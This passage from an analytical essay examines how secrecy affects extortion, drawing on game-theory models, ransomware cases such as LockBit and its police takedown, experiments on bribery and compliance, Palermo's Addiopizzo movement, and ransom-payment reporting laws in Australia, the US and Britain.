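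Nobody has measured q, the chance that a supplier's extortion of a customer becomes known. For cyber-attacks, Amir and colleagues roughly estimated that only about 5 per cent of recorded breaches in the average industry were publicly known. If extortion by suppliers became known as rarely, the business a supplier risked losing would have to be worth more than 22 times the gain from extortion to deter it.

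Deterrence also weakens when a coercer extorts several victims at once, because it can lose its other customers' trust only once. Suppose each victim has a 30 per cent chance of talking, which is enough to deter the extortion of a single customer. A supplier that extorts three gains $30 million. The chance that at least one of them talks is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the expected loss is $29.6 million and the extortion is barely profitable. This assumes that the victims decide independently and that news of three victims drives away no more business than news of one. If it drove away more, the supplier would have more reason to hold back.

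### When publicity helps the coercer

Exposure may also bring the coercer a benefit B, by showing that it carries out its threats or keeps its promises. The condition for holding back becomes

δq(L − B) > g

If B is $20 million in the example, exposure costs the supplier a net $30 million, and the share of episodes that must become public to deter it rises to 10/27, or 37 per cent. If B is above about $39 million, even certain exposure would not deter the supplier, and once B exceeds L, publicity adds to its profit.

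*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how threats can both harm and help the coercer's reputation. A threat shows that the coercer is willing to be very uncooperative, which may make others less cooperative in return. But carrying it out also makes people afraid, and mafia members or school bullies may gain status that way. The essay concludes that the effects are probably bad for the coercer in most cases, but that this is far from certain.

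L is large when most of the coercer's income comes from people who can take their business elsewhere, and B is large when most of it comes from people who can't. A software company that locks out a clinic has more to fear from publicity while it is still looking for customers than it does once nearly every clinic depends on its system.

Even a ransomware gang can have a reputation to protect. In December 2022 an affiliate of LockBit attacked a children's hospital, and the group apologised on its leak site, gave the hospital the decryption key for free and claimed to have expelled the affiliate. Britain's National Crime Agency later found that he had stayed. He went on to build 127 more attacks and negotiate with 50 victims. LockBit gave up very little by apologising, since nobody outside the group could check whether it had expelled him.

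According to *Inside LockBit*, the group's administrator also offered free decryption keys to two victims with Russian connections and blamed the attacks on an infiltrator, though the victims complained that the keys did not work. He was probably more worried about the Russian police than about customers.

### Why victims believe the threat

The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained in 1982 why someone might carry out a threat that also hurts themselves, even when it is too late to change the victim's mind. Their example was a monopolist that starts a costly price war against a new rival. Other potential rivals who see the price war suspect that the firm always fights, and stay away.

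*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) extends the idea to extortion. A coercer meets targets one at a time. She may be "tough", in which case she punishes every refusal, or "weak", in which case she punishes only when it benefits her. Punishing reduces her payoff by c and the target's by r. Every target knows what happened to all the earlier ones, but not which type the coercer is.

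A weak coercer never punishes the last target, since there is nobody left to impress. With n ≥ 2 targets left, including the present one, she is certain to punish a refusal if the targets' belief that she is tough is at least

c / [r(1 + r/c)ⁿ⁻²]

This formula applies when every target is willing to pay if the threat is credible enough. With c = 1 and r = 1.3, the belief must be at least 77 per cent when two targets are left, 6 per cent when five are left, and 0.1 per cent when ten are left. A coercer with enough victims still to come will therefore carry out her threats even if nearly everyone thinks she is bluffing.

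What later targets learn depends on how each episode ends. If someone refuses and the coercer does nothing, later targets know that she is weak. If she punishes the refusal, their belief that she is tough rises or at least holds steady. If the target pays, their belief does not change, because both weak and tough coercers would have taken the money.

Payers who keep quiet do not damage a coercer's reputation for carrying out threats, but she needs later targets to hear about her punishments. Punishing a refusal that costs her $1 million to punish, and would bring in $4 million if every later target heard about it, is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of them do. Refusers she let off can also help her by keeping quiet, because later targets then don't learn that she failed to carry out her threat.

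A corrupt judge gets this kind of publicity without effort, because sentences are public even when the bribes are secret. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, whom Dal Bó and colleagues quote, noted that one judge caught extorting defendants had sentenced more people to death than any other judge in Cook County, Illinois. This does not prove that the judge imposed any of those sentences because a defendant refused to pay. Harsh sentences also would not persuade the next defendant to pay unless somebody, such as a defence lawyer, explained the reason for them.

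A gang can also make its threats credible by buying the means of violence in advance. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, victims are unsure how much the gang has invested. Suppose arming itself costs a gang $100,000 and each shop would pay $5,000. The gang needs more than 20 shops to profit, so small groups of potential victims are safe in this model. If every shopkeeper paid on demand, the gang could save its money and bluff. Some shopkeepers therefore refuse, and if the gang is armed, it hurts them. Silence matters less here because a shopkeeper who has never heard of another victim can still work out that the gang may well be armed.

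Konrad and Skaperdas (1998) also found in *Extortion* that gangs destroy property even when everyone acts sensibly, and that gangs may become more active when police protection increases.

Once a gang's name frightens people, other criminals can borrow it. *Payment, Protection and Punishment* (Smith and Varese, 2001) models a town where "fakers" demand money in the Mafia's name. Suppose a man asks a shopkeeper for $1,000, and a real mafioso would do $5,000 of damage if she refused. She is better off paying if there is more than a one-in-five chance that he is real. Because people pay, more fakers turn up, until the chance falls below one in five and shopkeepers start to refuse. Some of the men they refuse are real mafiosi, who punish them to restore the Mafia's reputation. Paying then makes sense again, and the fakers return.

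Smith and Varese conclude that a world with mafias is inherently turbulent, contrary to the common view that racketeers have perfect control of their territory. Changes in policing, quarrels over succession and even inflation can set off violence, which lasts until people know what to believe again. Silence probably makes this worse, because a shopkeeper who could ask her neighbours whom they pay might spot an impostor, but if nobody talks, she can only test the demand by refusing it.

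Some ransomware relies on similar bluffs. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) describes a strain called Jigsaw that deleted some of the victim's files every hour until the victim paid. Another strain, Razy 5.0, claimed to do the same but deleted nothing.

### Why gangs keep some promises and break others

A gang that has received a ransom has little immediate reason to help the victim recover their files, since helping costs money. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, worked out when a gang should help anyway. Suppose the values victims place on their files are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, and helping a victim who pays costs the gang $1,000. If victims trust the gang to help, its most profitable demand is $50,500, which just under half of them will pay. The gang then makes an average profit of about $24,500 per victim.

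If a single broken promise would stop all later victims from paying, cheating saves $1,000 and loses $24,500 on every later victim. Only an absurdly impatient gang would cheat. (The paper puts the minimum δ for keeping promises at 0.02. That leaves out the chance that a later victim refuses, and including it gives about 0.04.)

At the other extreme, victims can't tell one gang from another and judge them all by their average behaviour. No gang can then improve its own reputation, so none has any reason to return files, and victims eventually stop paying. A gang with a good reputation therefore wants a recognisable brand, and its competitors want to imitate that brand.

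Cartwright and Cartwright also simulated intermediate cases in which each victim looks at what happened to the last n people who paid. Suppose n is 100, help costs the gang $10,000 and δ is 0.9. One broken promise lowers the ransom the gang can charge by 1 per cent, or about $550. Even if every later victim pays, the gang loses less than $5,000 in today's money, so it gains by breaking the promise and saving the $10,000. In the simulations with this cost and δ, the gang did best by never returning files, except when victims looked at only the last two payers. When help cost $1,000 and the gang cared about the future as much as the present, always returning files was best.

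When payers stay silent, a gang has less reason to keep its word, because fewer later victims hear of each broken promise. For decryption keys, a few complaints may still be enough to make the gang keep its word. In the first example, with δ at 0.9, a complaint that stopped all later payments would cost the gang about $220,000. The gang would then gain by spending $1,000 on help for a payer even if only one cheated payer in 200 complained publicly.

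Victims can test a decryption key, but they can't check whether stolen data has been deleted. A payer who wanted to warn others would have nothing to report unless the data turned up somewhere. Gangs should therefore be more reliable about providing keys than about deleting data, and the evidence fits this reasonably well. Only three of the 119 payers in the Dutch records never received a key, whereas LockBit often kept payers' data. But the National Crime Agency also found numerous cases in which LockBit's keys failed and nobody helped the victim.

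Reliability also varies between gangs and over time. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 industry survey which found that payers recovered their data only about half the time. They suggest that some criminals were building a lasting business while others wanted quick money. The strains CryptoLocker and CryptoWall were known for returning files, while WannaCry was known for not returning them.

The chance to sell stolen data gives a ransomware gang less reason to keep its word. Li and Liao (2021) find in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware* that a gang that can only threaten to publish earns the most by always leaking data when victims refuse to pay and never when they pay. If the gang can also sell the data, a perfect reputation is no longer the most profitable, because maintaining it would mean never selling the files of victims who paid. Those victims are also less likely to notice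 a private sale than a leak.

*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) suggests that insurers or the authorities could keep an accurate record of which attackers honour their promises, since rational victims pay only if they expect to recover their files. But making that record public would help reliable gangs get paid. Police who publicise a gang's broken promises face a milder problem. They damage the gang's business, but if it does usually return files, they may also discourage victims from paying when they would have got their files back.

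### What a leak site leaves out

Suppose a gang attacks 100 organisations. Thirty pay before the gang names them, and 70 refuse. The gang puts 50 of the refusers on its leak site and leaves out the other 20, perhaps because it stole nothing worth publishing from them. Anyone who looks at the site sees 50 punishments and no settlements. Refusal appears always to lead to exposure, even though 20 of the 70 refusers were not exposed.

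LockBit's records give some idea of how many victims never appear on leak sites. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), collected the names of 12,250 victims from the leak sites of 134 groups. LockBit 3.0, the version of the ransomware in use before the police action of February 2024, accounted for 1,574 of them up to that point. According to the National Crime Agency, the group's own systems recorded more than 7,000 attacks built between June 2022 and February 2024, though some may never have gone ahead. They also recorded at least 2,110 victims who had negotiated to some degree, which is more than the number named on the site.

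The site also advertised LockBit to criminals thinking of joining, and made it look more lucrative than it was. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates the agency identified had paid thousands to join and never received a ransom.

Researchers can read too much into leak sites as well. Gangs had published data from 37 per cent of the American victims on the sites, compared with 40 to 45 per cent in other countries, and Meurs and colleagues suggest from this that American companies are more willing to pay. But the shares for Canada and Italy were about as low as the American one, and for half of all victims the dataset did not record whether the gang had published anything. The data also exclude companies that paid before the gang named them.

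A leak site shows observers that the gang can carry out its threats and sometimes does. To estimate how often, they would also need to hear from victims who refused to pay and were never listed. Settlements don't appear on the site, so observers can learn almost nothing from it about how many victims pay, although a gang that maintains its site for years is presumably earning money. Some entries may also be false. After the police action, LockBit filled a new site with old victims and with attacks that used other groups' ransomware.

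A firm that extorts its customers has no leak site, so outsiders usually see neither the payments nor the punishments. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a supplier has extorted a customer, and a 22 per cent chance that she would have heard about it if it had. Having heard nothing, she should lower her estimate only to 8 per cent. Silence is better evidence against habitual extortion. If an extorting supplier would by now have extorted ten customers, and she had the same chance of hearing about each, her estimate should fall below 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the ten silences are independent, which they are not if the supplier makes every customer sign a confidentiality agreement.

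### The police action against LockBit

The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* disclosed in February 2024 that LockBit's systems still held data from victims who had paid, which those victims had been unable to check. The agency and its partners had infiltrated the group, which the agency held responsible for a quarter of the previous year's ransomware attacks, and taken over its leak site. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* describes how the agency redesigned the site, published daily revelations about the group there for a week, and then shut it down. The agency's head, Graeme Biggar, said the operation had damaged the group's capability and "most notably" its credibility.

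LockBit shrank considerably afterwards. The table uses the NCA's figures, attack counts from the security company NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2024), and an estimate by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, cited in *Inside LockBit*.

| Measure | Change after February 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | From 194 identified to 69 active by May | National Crime Agency |
| Monthly attacks in the UK | Down 73% by May | National Crime Agency |
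| Attacks worldwide | 11 in June, out of 331 by all groups | NCC Group |
| Ransom revenue | Down almost 80% | Chainalysis |

The fall in affiliates is probably smaller than it looks, because 46 of the original 194 had never built an attack. The other figures are hard to dismiss, but they do not isolate the effect of the revelations. The police had also seized servers, arrested two people, frozen cryptocurrency accounts and obtained keys that victims could use for free. In May they named LockBit's leader, and sanctions on him made paying the group legally risky.

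If victims had stopped trusting LockBit, a smaller share of them would have paid. The database that intruders leaked in 2025 covers the revived group from December 2024 to April 2025. *Inside LockBit* counts 208 negotiation chats in it, many without any reply from the victim. Nineteen payment addresses from the chats had received a total of about 6.8 bitcoin, very roughly $600,000. Smeets counted only eight payments in the same period, perhaps because some ransoms arrived in parts. Few victims seem to have paid, but without a matching figure from before the police action, nobody can say whether the share had fallen.

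Meurs and colleagues looked at police actions more widely, including arrests, sanctions, seizures of cryptocurrency, the release of free keys and the takedown of leak sites. In 17 cases, the group was still active when the authorities (or, in at least one case, activist hackers) acted against it. Seven of the groups then stopped, eight carried on and two changed their names. Groups stopped after five of the eight actions that included a leak-site takedown, compared with two of the nine others. Yet nine of the 13 experts they interviewed had expected takedowns to be merely symbolic. One police officer thought a takedown only damages a gang's reputation, but that damage may be why it works.

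But the numbers are tiny, and some of the groups would have stopped anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an average lifespan of only 70 days for ransomware strains in 2022. Few groups changed their names after a police action. A gang that changes its name escapes its record with the police, but it also loses any reputation for returning files unless it lets people know who it used to be.

Most of the groups that carried on named fewer victims afterwards, though the average drop could easily be due to chance. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*, such groups also choose less prominent victims, but Meurs and colleagues found no significant change in the share of victims that were large companies. The most dramatic drop, LockBit's from 1,574 named victims to 19, is misleading because the data end two weeks after the police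 action. LockBit had been naming about 80 victims a month, and 19 in two weeks is roughly 40 a month.

Leak sites are also a poor way to measure lost trust, because victims who stop trusting a gang refuse to pay and so are more likely to be named. Suppose a gang attacks 100 organisations a month, of which 40 pay and 60 appear on its site. The police then reveal that the gang keeps payers' data. Some affiliates leave, attacks fall to 75 a month, and only 15 victims pay. The site still gains 60 names a month, even though the number of payments has fallen by more than 60 per cent.

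## How knowing what other victims did changes resistance

If every victim described what had happened, other possible victims would know whom to avoid and which threats were bluffs. But the burden of speaking falls on the victim, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### Why too few victims speak

In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published warning about a coercer fits the definition well. Suppose a supplier has extorted ten customers, and one of them describes the extortion publicly. Doing so costs that customer $6,000 in legal fees and lost goodwill. The account gives each of the other nine information worth $1,000, such as which threats the supplier made and when it backed down.

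| | None of the other nine speaks | All nine others speak |
|---|---|---|
| The customer stays silent | $0 | +$9,000 |
| The customer speaks | −$6,000 | +$3,000 |

Whatever the others do, each customer is $6,000 better off staying silent. So all ten stay silent and gain nothing, although each would gain $3,000 if they all spoke. Counting the supplier's future customers makes the loss from silence bigger but doesn't change anyone's choice. If 50 of them would also gain $1,000 each from a warning, the warning would be worth $59,000 to other people, but the victim who gave it would still lose $6,000.

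Hearing from other victims may not help a victim resist, contrary to the assumption in the example. Someone who learns that all her neighbours paid may decide that paying is normal.

### When victims can see each other pay

*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* (Andrighetto and Grieco, 2020) reports an experiment with 171 students in Rome that tested how victims influence one another. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, one A and two Bs. The instructions referred to the players only by these letters and avoided loaded terms.

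In each round, the Bs earned tokens, which were worth money, by answering three quiz questions. A saw what each B had earned and asked each of them for some of it. Each B could then hand over all, some or none of the requested sum. A could punish either B by removing up to three questions from that B's next round, paying 10 tokens for each question removed.

The experiment had four versions. In the last, each B also learned how much A had asked of the other B in the previous round and how much the other B had given.

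| Version | Who played A | A's income | Share of Bs' earnings that A asked for | Share of the request that Bs handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chosen at random | Quiz and Bs' tokens | 35.6% | 28.6% |
| Role choice | Those keenest to | Quiz and Bs' tokens | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| Role choice, no quiz income for A | Those keenest to | Bs' tokens only | 45.7% | 33.1% |
| The same, with feedback on the other B | Those keenest to | Bs' tokens only | 48.0% | 32.9% |

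The last two versions differ only in the feedback, and the Bs handed over almost exactly the same share in both. But the feedback seemed to make the Bs behave more alike. Those who learned that the other B had given at least 30 per cent of the request gave 47 per cent on average, while those who learned that the other had given less gave 23 per cent. In the first round, before any feedback, the shares that the two Bs gave differed by 42 percentage points. The gap fell to about 8 points from the second round, then widened again in the last. The feedback apparently encouraged payment when the other B had complied about as much as it discouraged payment when the other had resisted.

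Some of this similarity may have come from A. Both Bs faced the same A, who tended to ask them for similar amounts, so a greedy or timid A could have influenced both in the same way. The link between the two Bs remained when Andrighetto and Grieco controlled for the size of the request, the B's earnings and any punishment, but that analysis lists only 15 subjects. They also calculate that their sample was large enough to detect all but very small effects on the average, but they count the 300 decisions in the feedback version as the sample, and those decisions came from only 30 people in 15 groups. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect of feedback on the average.

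Andrighetto and Grieco conclude that when victims can see what other victims do, conformity rather than punishment drives compliance. Their claim about punishment is doubtful. Across all four versions of the experiment, each question that A (the extorter) removed as punishment was associated with a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share that B (the victim) handed over next. They found no such effect in the feedback version, but 15 subjects are too few to rule one out. In the tenth round, when A could no longer punish anyone, the share that Bs handed over fell to 17.5 per cent across the whole experiment.

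The As also asked for more from Bs who had handed over more in the previous round, as one would expect a coercer to do with a known payer.

The feedback left out whether A had punished the other B, so the Bs could not learn from it whether A was bluffing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of publishing payments than about the effect of publishing what happens to people who refuse. Where most victims pay, a campaign that publicises how many pay could make paying seem normal.

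### When victims can see who asks for less

I Paid a Bribe, a website launched in India in 2010, lets people anonymously report bribes that officials demanded from them. Versions of it now operate in many countries, but nobody has good figures on bribery before and after they appeared. In *I paid a bribe*, Ryvkin, Serra and Tremewan (2017) therefore imitated the website in a laboratory with 336 students at Florida State University.

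Each session had seven officials and seven citizens, who played ten rounds. Every citizen had to buy a licence, which was the same at every office and had an official fee of 20 units of the experiment's currency. At the start of each round, each official decided whether to demand a bribe of up to 50 units on top of the fee. Each citizen began at a random office and could pay there or visit others at a cost of 5 units each.

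In three of the four versions, players could use a bulletin board to report the bribes they had encountered. Citizens could read it only after first deciding whether to pay or move on.

| Bulletin board | Average bribe demanded | Average bribe paid | False posts by citizens | False posts by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.80 | 9.12 | n/a | n/a |
| Names the office, only citizens can post | 7.54 | 4.95 | 5.8% | n/a |
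| Names the office, officials can post too | 10.39 | 7.31 | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| Like the website: no office named, officials can post too | 10.17 | 7.40 | 12.2% | 92.7% |

The board that named offices and kept officials out cut demands by 36 per cent and payments by 46 per cent. The other two boards had smaller effects that could be due to chance, although Ryvkin and colleagues think that naming offices reduced payments even when officials could post. Officials used the boards to mislead citizens, for instance by advertising a low bribe at their own office or inventing high bribes at other offices. Those who demanded the largest bribes were the most likely to lie.

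Posting was free and anonymous, but in a typical round only half the citizens posted on the most effective board, and fewer did on the other two. This is expected of a public good, since a citizen who had already found an office gained little by telling others about it. Half was still enough, because every citizen could read every post.

Officials seem to have asked for less because they expected citizens to go elsewhere within the same round, and perhaps because they disliked public exposure. They had no long-term reputation to protect, since Ryvkin and colleagues moved them to different offices with new labels after every round, and nobody could connect them with their earlier demands. If citizens could have recognised officials in later rounds, the board might have reduced bribes further.

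### Why the two experiments came out differently

A citizen could use what she learned to decide whether to try another office. Suppose her first office demands 12 units, visiting another costs 5, and she expects the others to demand 10 on average. Trying one at random would cost her about 15, so she pays the 12. If a post shows that a particular office demands only 4, going there costs 9, so she leaves. An official who expects this has a reason to ask for less.

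The Bs in Rome had no other A to go to. Learning what the other B had given could show them what was normal, or perhaps what A would tolerate, but it did not give them a better option. What they learned could therefore raise or lower compliance, whereas a citizen who found a cheaper office had good reason to use it.

The results from the board modelled on the website support this explanation. The board showed the size of bribes but not where officials had demanded them, and it did not reliably reduce bribes. This support is limited because nearly all the officials' posts on the board were false, and citizens may have stopped believing it.

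A warning that names an extorting supplier should therefore help customers who can still buy elsewhere more than those who are locked in. A shopkeeper in a Mafia district is locked in, because she can't choose a cheaper gang. Her neighbours can help her mainly by refusing to pay too.

### How refusal spreads or collapses

Suppose a gang charges each shop $10,000 a year and can afford to attack only one refuser a year, doing $50,000 of damage. If k shops refuse and the gang picks one at random, each refuser expects to lose $50,000 / k. Refusing is cheaper than paying if

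50,000 / k < 10,000

which means that more than five shops must refuse. If three refuse, each expects to lose about $16,700. One of them gives in, which raises the expected loss for the other two to $25,000, and soon all three are paying. If six refuse, each expects to lose about $8,300, so others join them. With 20 refusers the expected loss is only $2,500, and the gang has less income to spend on attacks. The same street can therefore settle into a state where everyone pays or one where everyone refuses.

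Secret refusal helps the gang almost as much as secret payment does, because shopkeepers can act only on the refusals they know about. If seven shops refuse but only three do so openly, a shopkeeper considering refusal believes she would be the fourth. She keeps paying because she expects to lose $12,500 if she refuses, although as the eighth refuser she would expect to lose only $6,250.

The example assumes that everyone knows how much damage the gang can do. Elsenbroich (2014), in *Simulating Extortees*, used an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules, to study what happens when shopkeepers judge the danger from what they see around them. In the model, a shopkeeper refuses to pay if

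p × a × d < m

where m is the payment the gang demands (50 units), d is the damage from punishment (a million units), and a is a number between 0 and 1 for the shopkeeper's attitude to risk. The perceived chance of punishment, p, jumps to 1 when the shopkeeper sees the gang punish someone nearby and falls by 0.01 in each later step without a punishment.

For a shopkeeper with a = 0.5, p falls to 0.01 after 99 quiet steps, but p × a × d is still 5,000, a hundred times the payment. She refuses only when p reaches zero, after 100 steps. One attack can therefore keep almost everyone who saw it paying for a long time, which helps explain why the simulation produced widespread payment with little punishment, as real rackets do. Resistance became more common only when shopkeepers noticed very few of the attacks on others. Elsenbroich considers such ignorance unrealistic because people talk and the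 media report attacks.

In this model, news makes resistance rarer because shopkeepers hear only about punishments. They never hear that someone refused and came to no harm, though such news would lower p at once. Leak sites are biased in much the same way.

Elsenbroich then had some shopkeepers think as a group, comparing the danger with G × m, the total that a group of G shops would pay, instead of with their own payment. In early results, only large groups made much difference. This is because, under the formula, the shopkeeper with a = 0.5 still waits the full 100 steps in a group of 100, and waits 91 in a group of 1,000. But these waits depend heavily on the assumed damage. If it were 10,000 units instead of a million, the shopkeeper in the group of 100 would refuse after one step.

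Elsenbroich started from the success of Addiopizzo, a Sicilian movement whose name means "goodbye, pizzo" (protection money). She suggests it raised resistance by making shopkeepers feel part of a large enough group.

### Libero Grassi, who refused in public almost alone

In January 1991 Libero Grassi, who owned a Palermo clothing factory with about 100 workers, announced in an open letter in the city's newspaper that he would no longer pay extortion. The letter began "Dear extortionist." He also gave the police the names of his extortionists, which led to five arrests in March. The mayor and the press visited his factory to show support, and he appeared on national television.

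Other business owners accused Grassi of damaging the city's image, and customers stayed away for fear of the Mafia. He argued that the racket would not last long if everyone reported it and named names. On 29 August a mafioso shot him dead near his home.

By one estimate, about half of Palermo's businesses were refusing to pay around that time, whereas Grassi believed that all his colleagues paid. Even if the estimate was right, the others' refusal did not protect him as long as they kept it quiet, and the Mafia had an obvious person to punish. His murder also showed everyone else that refusing publicly could get them killed.

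### How Addiopizzo made refusal public

A group of young people founded Addiopizzo in Palermo in 2004. In 2005 they asked consumers to pledge support for shops that did not pay extortionists, and published 3,500 signatures, according to Addiopizzo's timeline. The following year, 100 shopkeepers publicly refused to pay. The movement publishes a list of such businesses. Addiopizzo's *WHAT WE DO* describes buying from them, or "critical consumption", as its main strategy, alongside free help for victims.

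The consumers' promise gives a shopkeeper a private reason to speak. In the example of the ten customers, anyone who received more than $6,000 for speaking would speak even if the others stayed silent. Publishing many names together also means that nobody has to be the only target, as Grassi was.

However, Addiopizzo does much of its recruiting in private. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, activists first win a shopkeeper's trust by talking about shared values, then discuss the harm the Mafia does and what the shopkeeper could do about it. They invite the shopkeeper to meet other supporters in a safe place, and to build ties with them and the police, only after these conversations. The shopkeeper can thus find out how many others will refuse to pay before taking any public risk.

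Barcelona School of Economics' *Coordinating against the Mafia* reports preliminary evidence that many of the movement's member firms do not publicise their membership, and that members underestimate how many other members are in their neighbourhood. As in the example of the seven refusers, this could discourage shopkeepers who would join if they knew the true number.

### What Addiopizzo achieved

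*Coordinating against the Mafia* describes a field experiment planned to test whether better information and easier coordination made member firms more active. The pandemic stopped it, and the shops that had agreed to take part closed permanently. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the movement's effect from the effect of the many arrests in the same period.

*The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories* (2020) credits Addiopizzo with reducing payments in Palermo. It argues that action from above had failed because paying had become a social norm in Sicily, and that the movement helped to change that norm. This fits the Rome experiment, in which victims moved towards what they saw others do. But payments could also have fallen because the police weakened the gangs, in which case refusing would have become more common without any earlier change in norms.

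*Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) compares the locations of known extortion and of Addiopizzo members in Palermo between 2004 and 2015. It finds marked differences between districts but calls its data problematic. Any such map is hard to interpret because extortion usually becomes known when victims report it. If the movement persuades more victims to report, a district can appear to get worse as resistance grows. Firms with more employees and in better-educated districts are also more likely to join, and they might have resisted more anyway.

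The Barcelona page cites estimates that more than two-thirds of Sicilian firms still pay, at an average of about €880 a month. Daniele Marannano, one of Addiopizzo's founders, told Lo Verso in *Pizzo e silenzi, c'è chi si è fatto avanti a chiedere soldi* (2026) that hundreds of business owners in Palermo had cooperated with the authorities over the past 20 years. He acknowledged that resistance had grown mostly in parts of the centre and much less on the outskirts. If a shop's safety depends on how many of its neighbours refuse to pay, refusals in the centre do little to protect shops on the outskirts.

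*L'allarme di Addiopizzo sulle estorsioni a Palermo* (La Mela, 2026) describes damage, threats and demands in 2026 against many businesses around San Lorenzo and Tommaso Natale, on the city's outskirts. Some victims reported them, and Addiopizzo appealed to those still paying in silence not to leave these victims on their own. By November, gangs were asking some businesses for as much as €1,500 before Christmas, according to Sicilianews24's *Palermo, Cosa nostra torna a chiedere il pizzo per Natale* (2026). Giovan Battista Zappulla, who owns a long-established tyre workshop, reported his extortionists and allowed the press to name him.

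Threatened businesses can now get more help than Grassi did. His fellow business owners shunned him, but Palermo's main traders' association now offers free video surveillance, private guards and legal help (LiveSicilia, *Confcommercio Palermo lancia 'Imprese mai sole', aiuto concreto contro intimidazioni*, 2026). In November, an anti-racket group began a campaign asking business owners to talk to it before they pay. It offers a confidential conversation and does not press anyone to go to the police at once (Ferraro, *Cosa nostra bussa alla porta dei negozi, allarme Natale a Palermo*, 2026). Gangs still tell shopkeepers that the money is for prisoners, much as they told Grassi. In July, Addiopizzo complained that security failures in prisons were discouraging victims from reporting extortion (LiveSicilia, *Addiopizzo*, 2026).

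Free-riding persists even with this help. Marannano told Lo Verso that some business owners around San Lorenzo were turning the extortionists away on their own without telling the authorities, hoping that arrests would solve the problem. But arrests depend partly on somebody giving evidence. He called the hope an illusion, because the gangs' next collectors often return to those who did not cooperate with the authorities. Marannano has an interest in persuading people to come forward, and nobody has published a count that would test his claim. If he is right, shopkeepers who report extortion protect themselves as well as their neighbours, so they have more reason to speak than the ten customers in the example.

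## Laws that require victims to report attacks and payments

When victims have too little reason to disclose an attack, a government can require them to. Most such laws make victims report to an agency in confidence, so the police learn of the attack but the coercer's next target may not.

### Confidential reports and public ones

A sealed report is one that the receiving agency must keep confidential, so only the police and the officials who work with them see it. Investors, customers, other possible victims and other coercers can all read a public filing, such as the one a listed American company makes after a serious cyber incident.

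The supplier in the earlier example refrained from extortion only if it expected more than about 22 per cent of episodes to become public. A law that put every episode into a confidential government database would not change the share that becomes public. It might still deter the supplier by making prosecution more likely, but this works only on coercers the police can reach. Most of the ransomware groups that target Britain are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026).

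An agency can pass on some of what it learns without naming the victim. Australia intends to use ransom payment reports partly to warn smaller firms about active threats, SecurityWeek reported. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* counts more than 4,400 warnings to Australian organisations about possible malicious activity in the year to June 2026, almost 80 per cent more than the year before. That total covers threats of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the payment reports contributed.

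Warnings like these can help a firm fix a weakness before an attack. A firm negotiating with a gang would rather know whether the gang kept its word to earlier payers. An agency could publish that too without naming anyone, much as British police did when they revealed that LockBit had retained payers' data. Australia has also created a board to review major incidents without assigning blame, but the government had not yet appointed its members when Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) was published.

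*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that governments should first decide what they will do with a report, because that determines what it must contain and how fast it must arrive. A report meant to stop a payment has to arrive before the payment is made, while one meant for annual statistics can wait. Healey cites an official US count of 22 federal agencies with reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. Victims therefore spend time during an attack giving several agencies much the same information.

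### How the rules compare

Since 30 May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act has required businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments. They must report within 72 hours of making the payment or learning of it, whatever the amount (*MinterEllison's Mandatory ransomware payment reporting obligations in force*). Gifts, services and data count as payments too. The duty also covers payments that a business knows someone else, such as a negotiator, has made on its behalf, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025).

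The US Congress passed a broader law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but its reporting duties cannot begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Poireault (2026), in *US*, quotes an estimate that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations.

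The table compares these two laws with the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for listed companies and with the plan Britain announced on 3 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What and when | Who receives it | Penalty | Protection for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, in force | Businesses with turnover of A$3 million or more; critical infrastructure | Ransom payments, within 72 hours of paying | Government, in confidence | Fine of up to A$19,800 | Legal limits on how officials use and share the report |
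| US listed companies, in force | Listed companies | Material incidents, within four business days of judging them material | The public | Action by the regulator; shareholders may also sue | No confidentiality, since the filing is public |
| US critical infrastructure, not yet in force | Larger firms in 16 sectors, and some others of any size | Incidents within 72 hours; ransom payments within 24 hours of paying | CISA, in confidence | Subpoena, referral to the Justice Department, possible loss of federal contracts | No release under freedom of information law; no use as evidence in enforcement actions |
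| UK plan, not yet law | Medium and large organisations; payers outside the ban | Attacks within 72 hours and again after 28 days; payments within 24 hours of paying | Government | Fines for breaking the payment ban; other details to follow | Details to follow |

The Australian law requires only victims who pay to report. Officials therefore learn about the payments, which victims most want to hide, but not how many victims refused, so they can't work out from the reports what share of victims pay. The American infrastructure rule and the British plan would collect reports of both attacks and payments. The rule for listed companies covers only material incidents, so a company that pays a small ransom after a minor attack may never have to tell investors.

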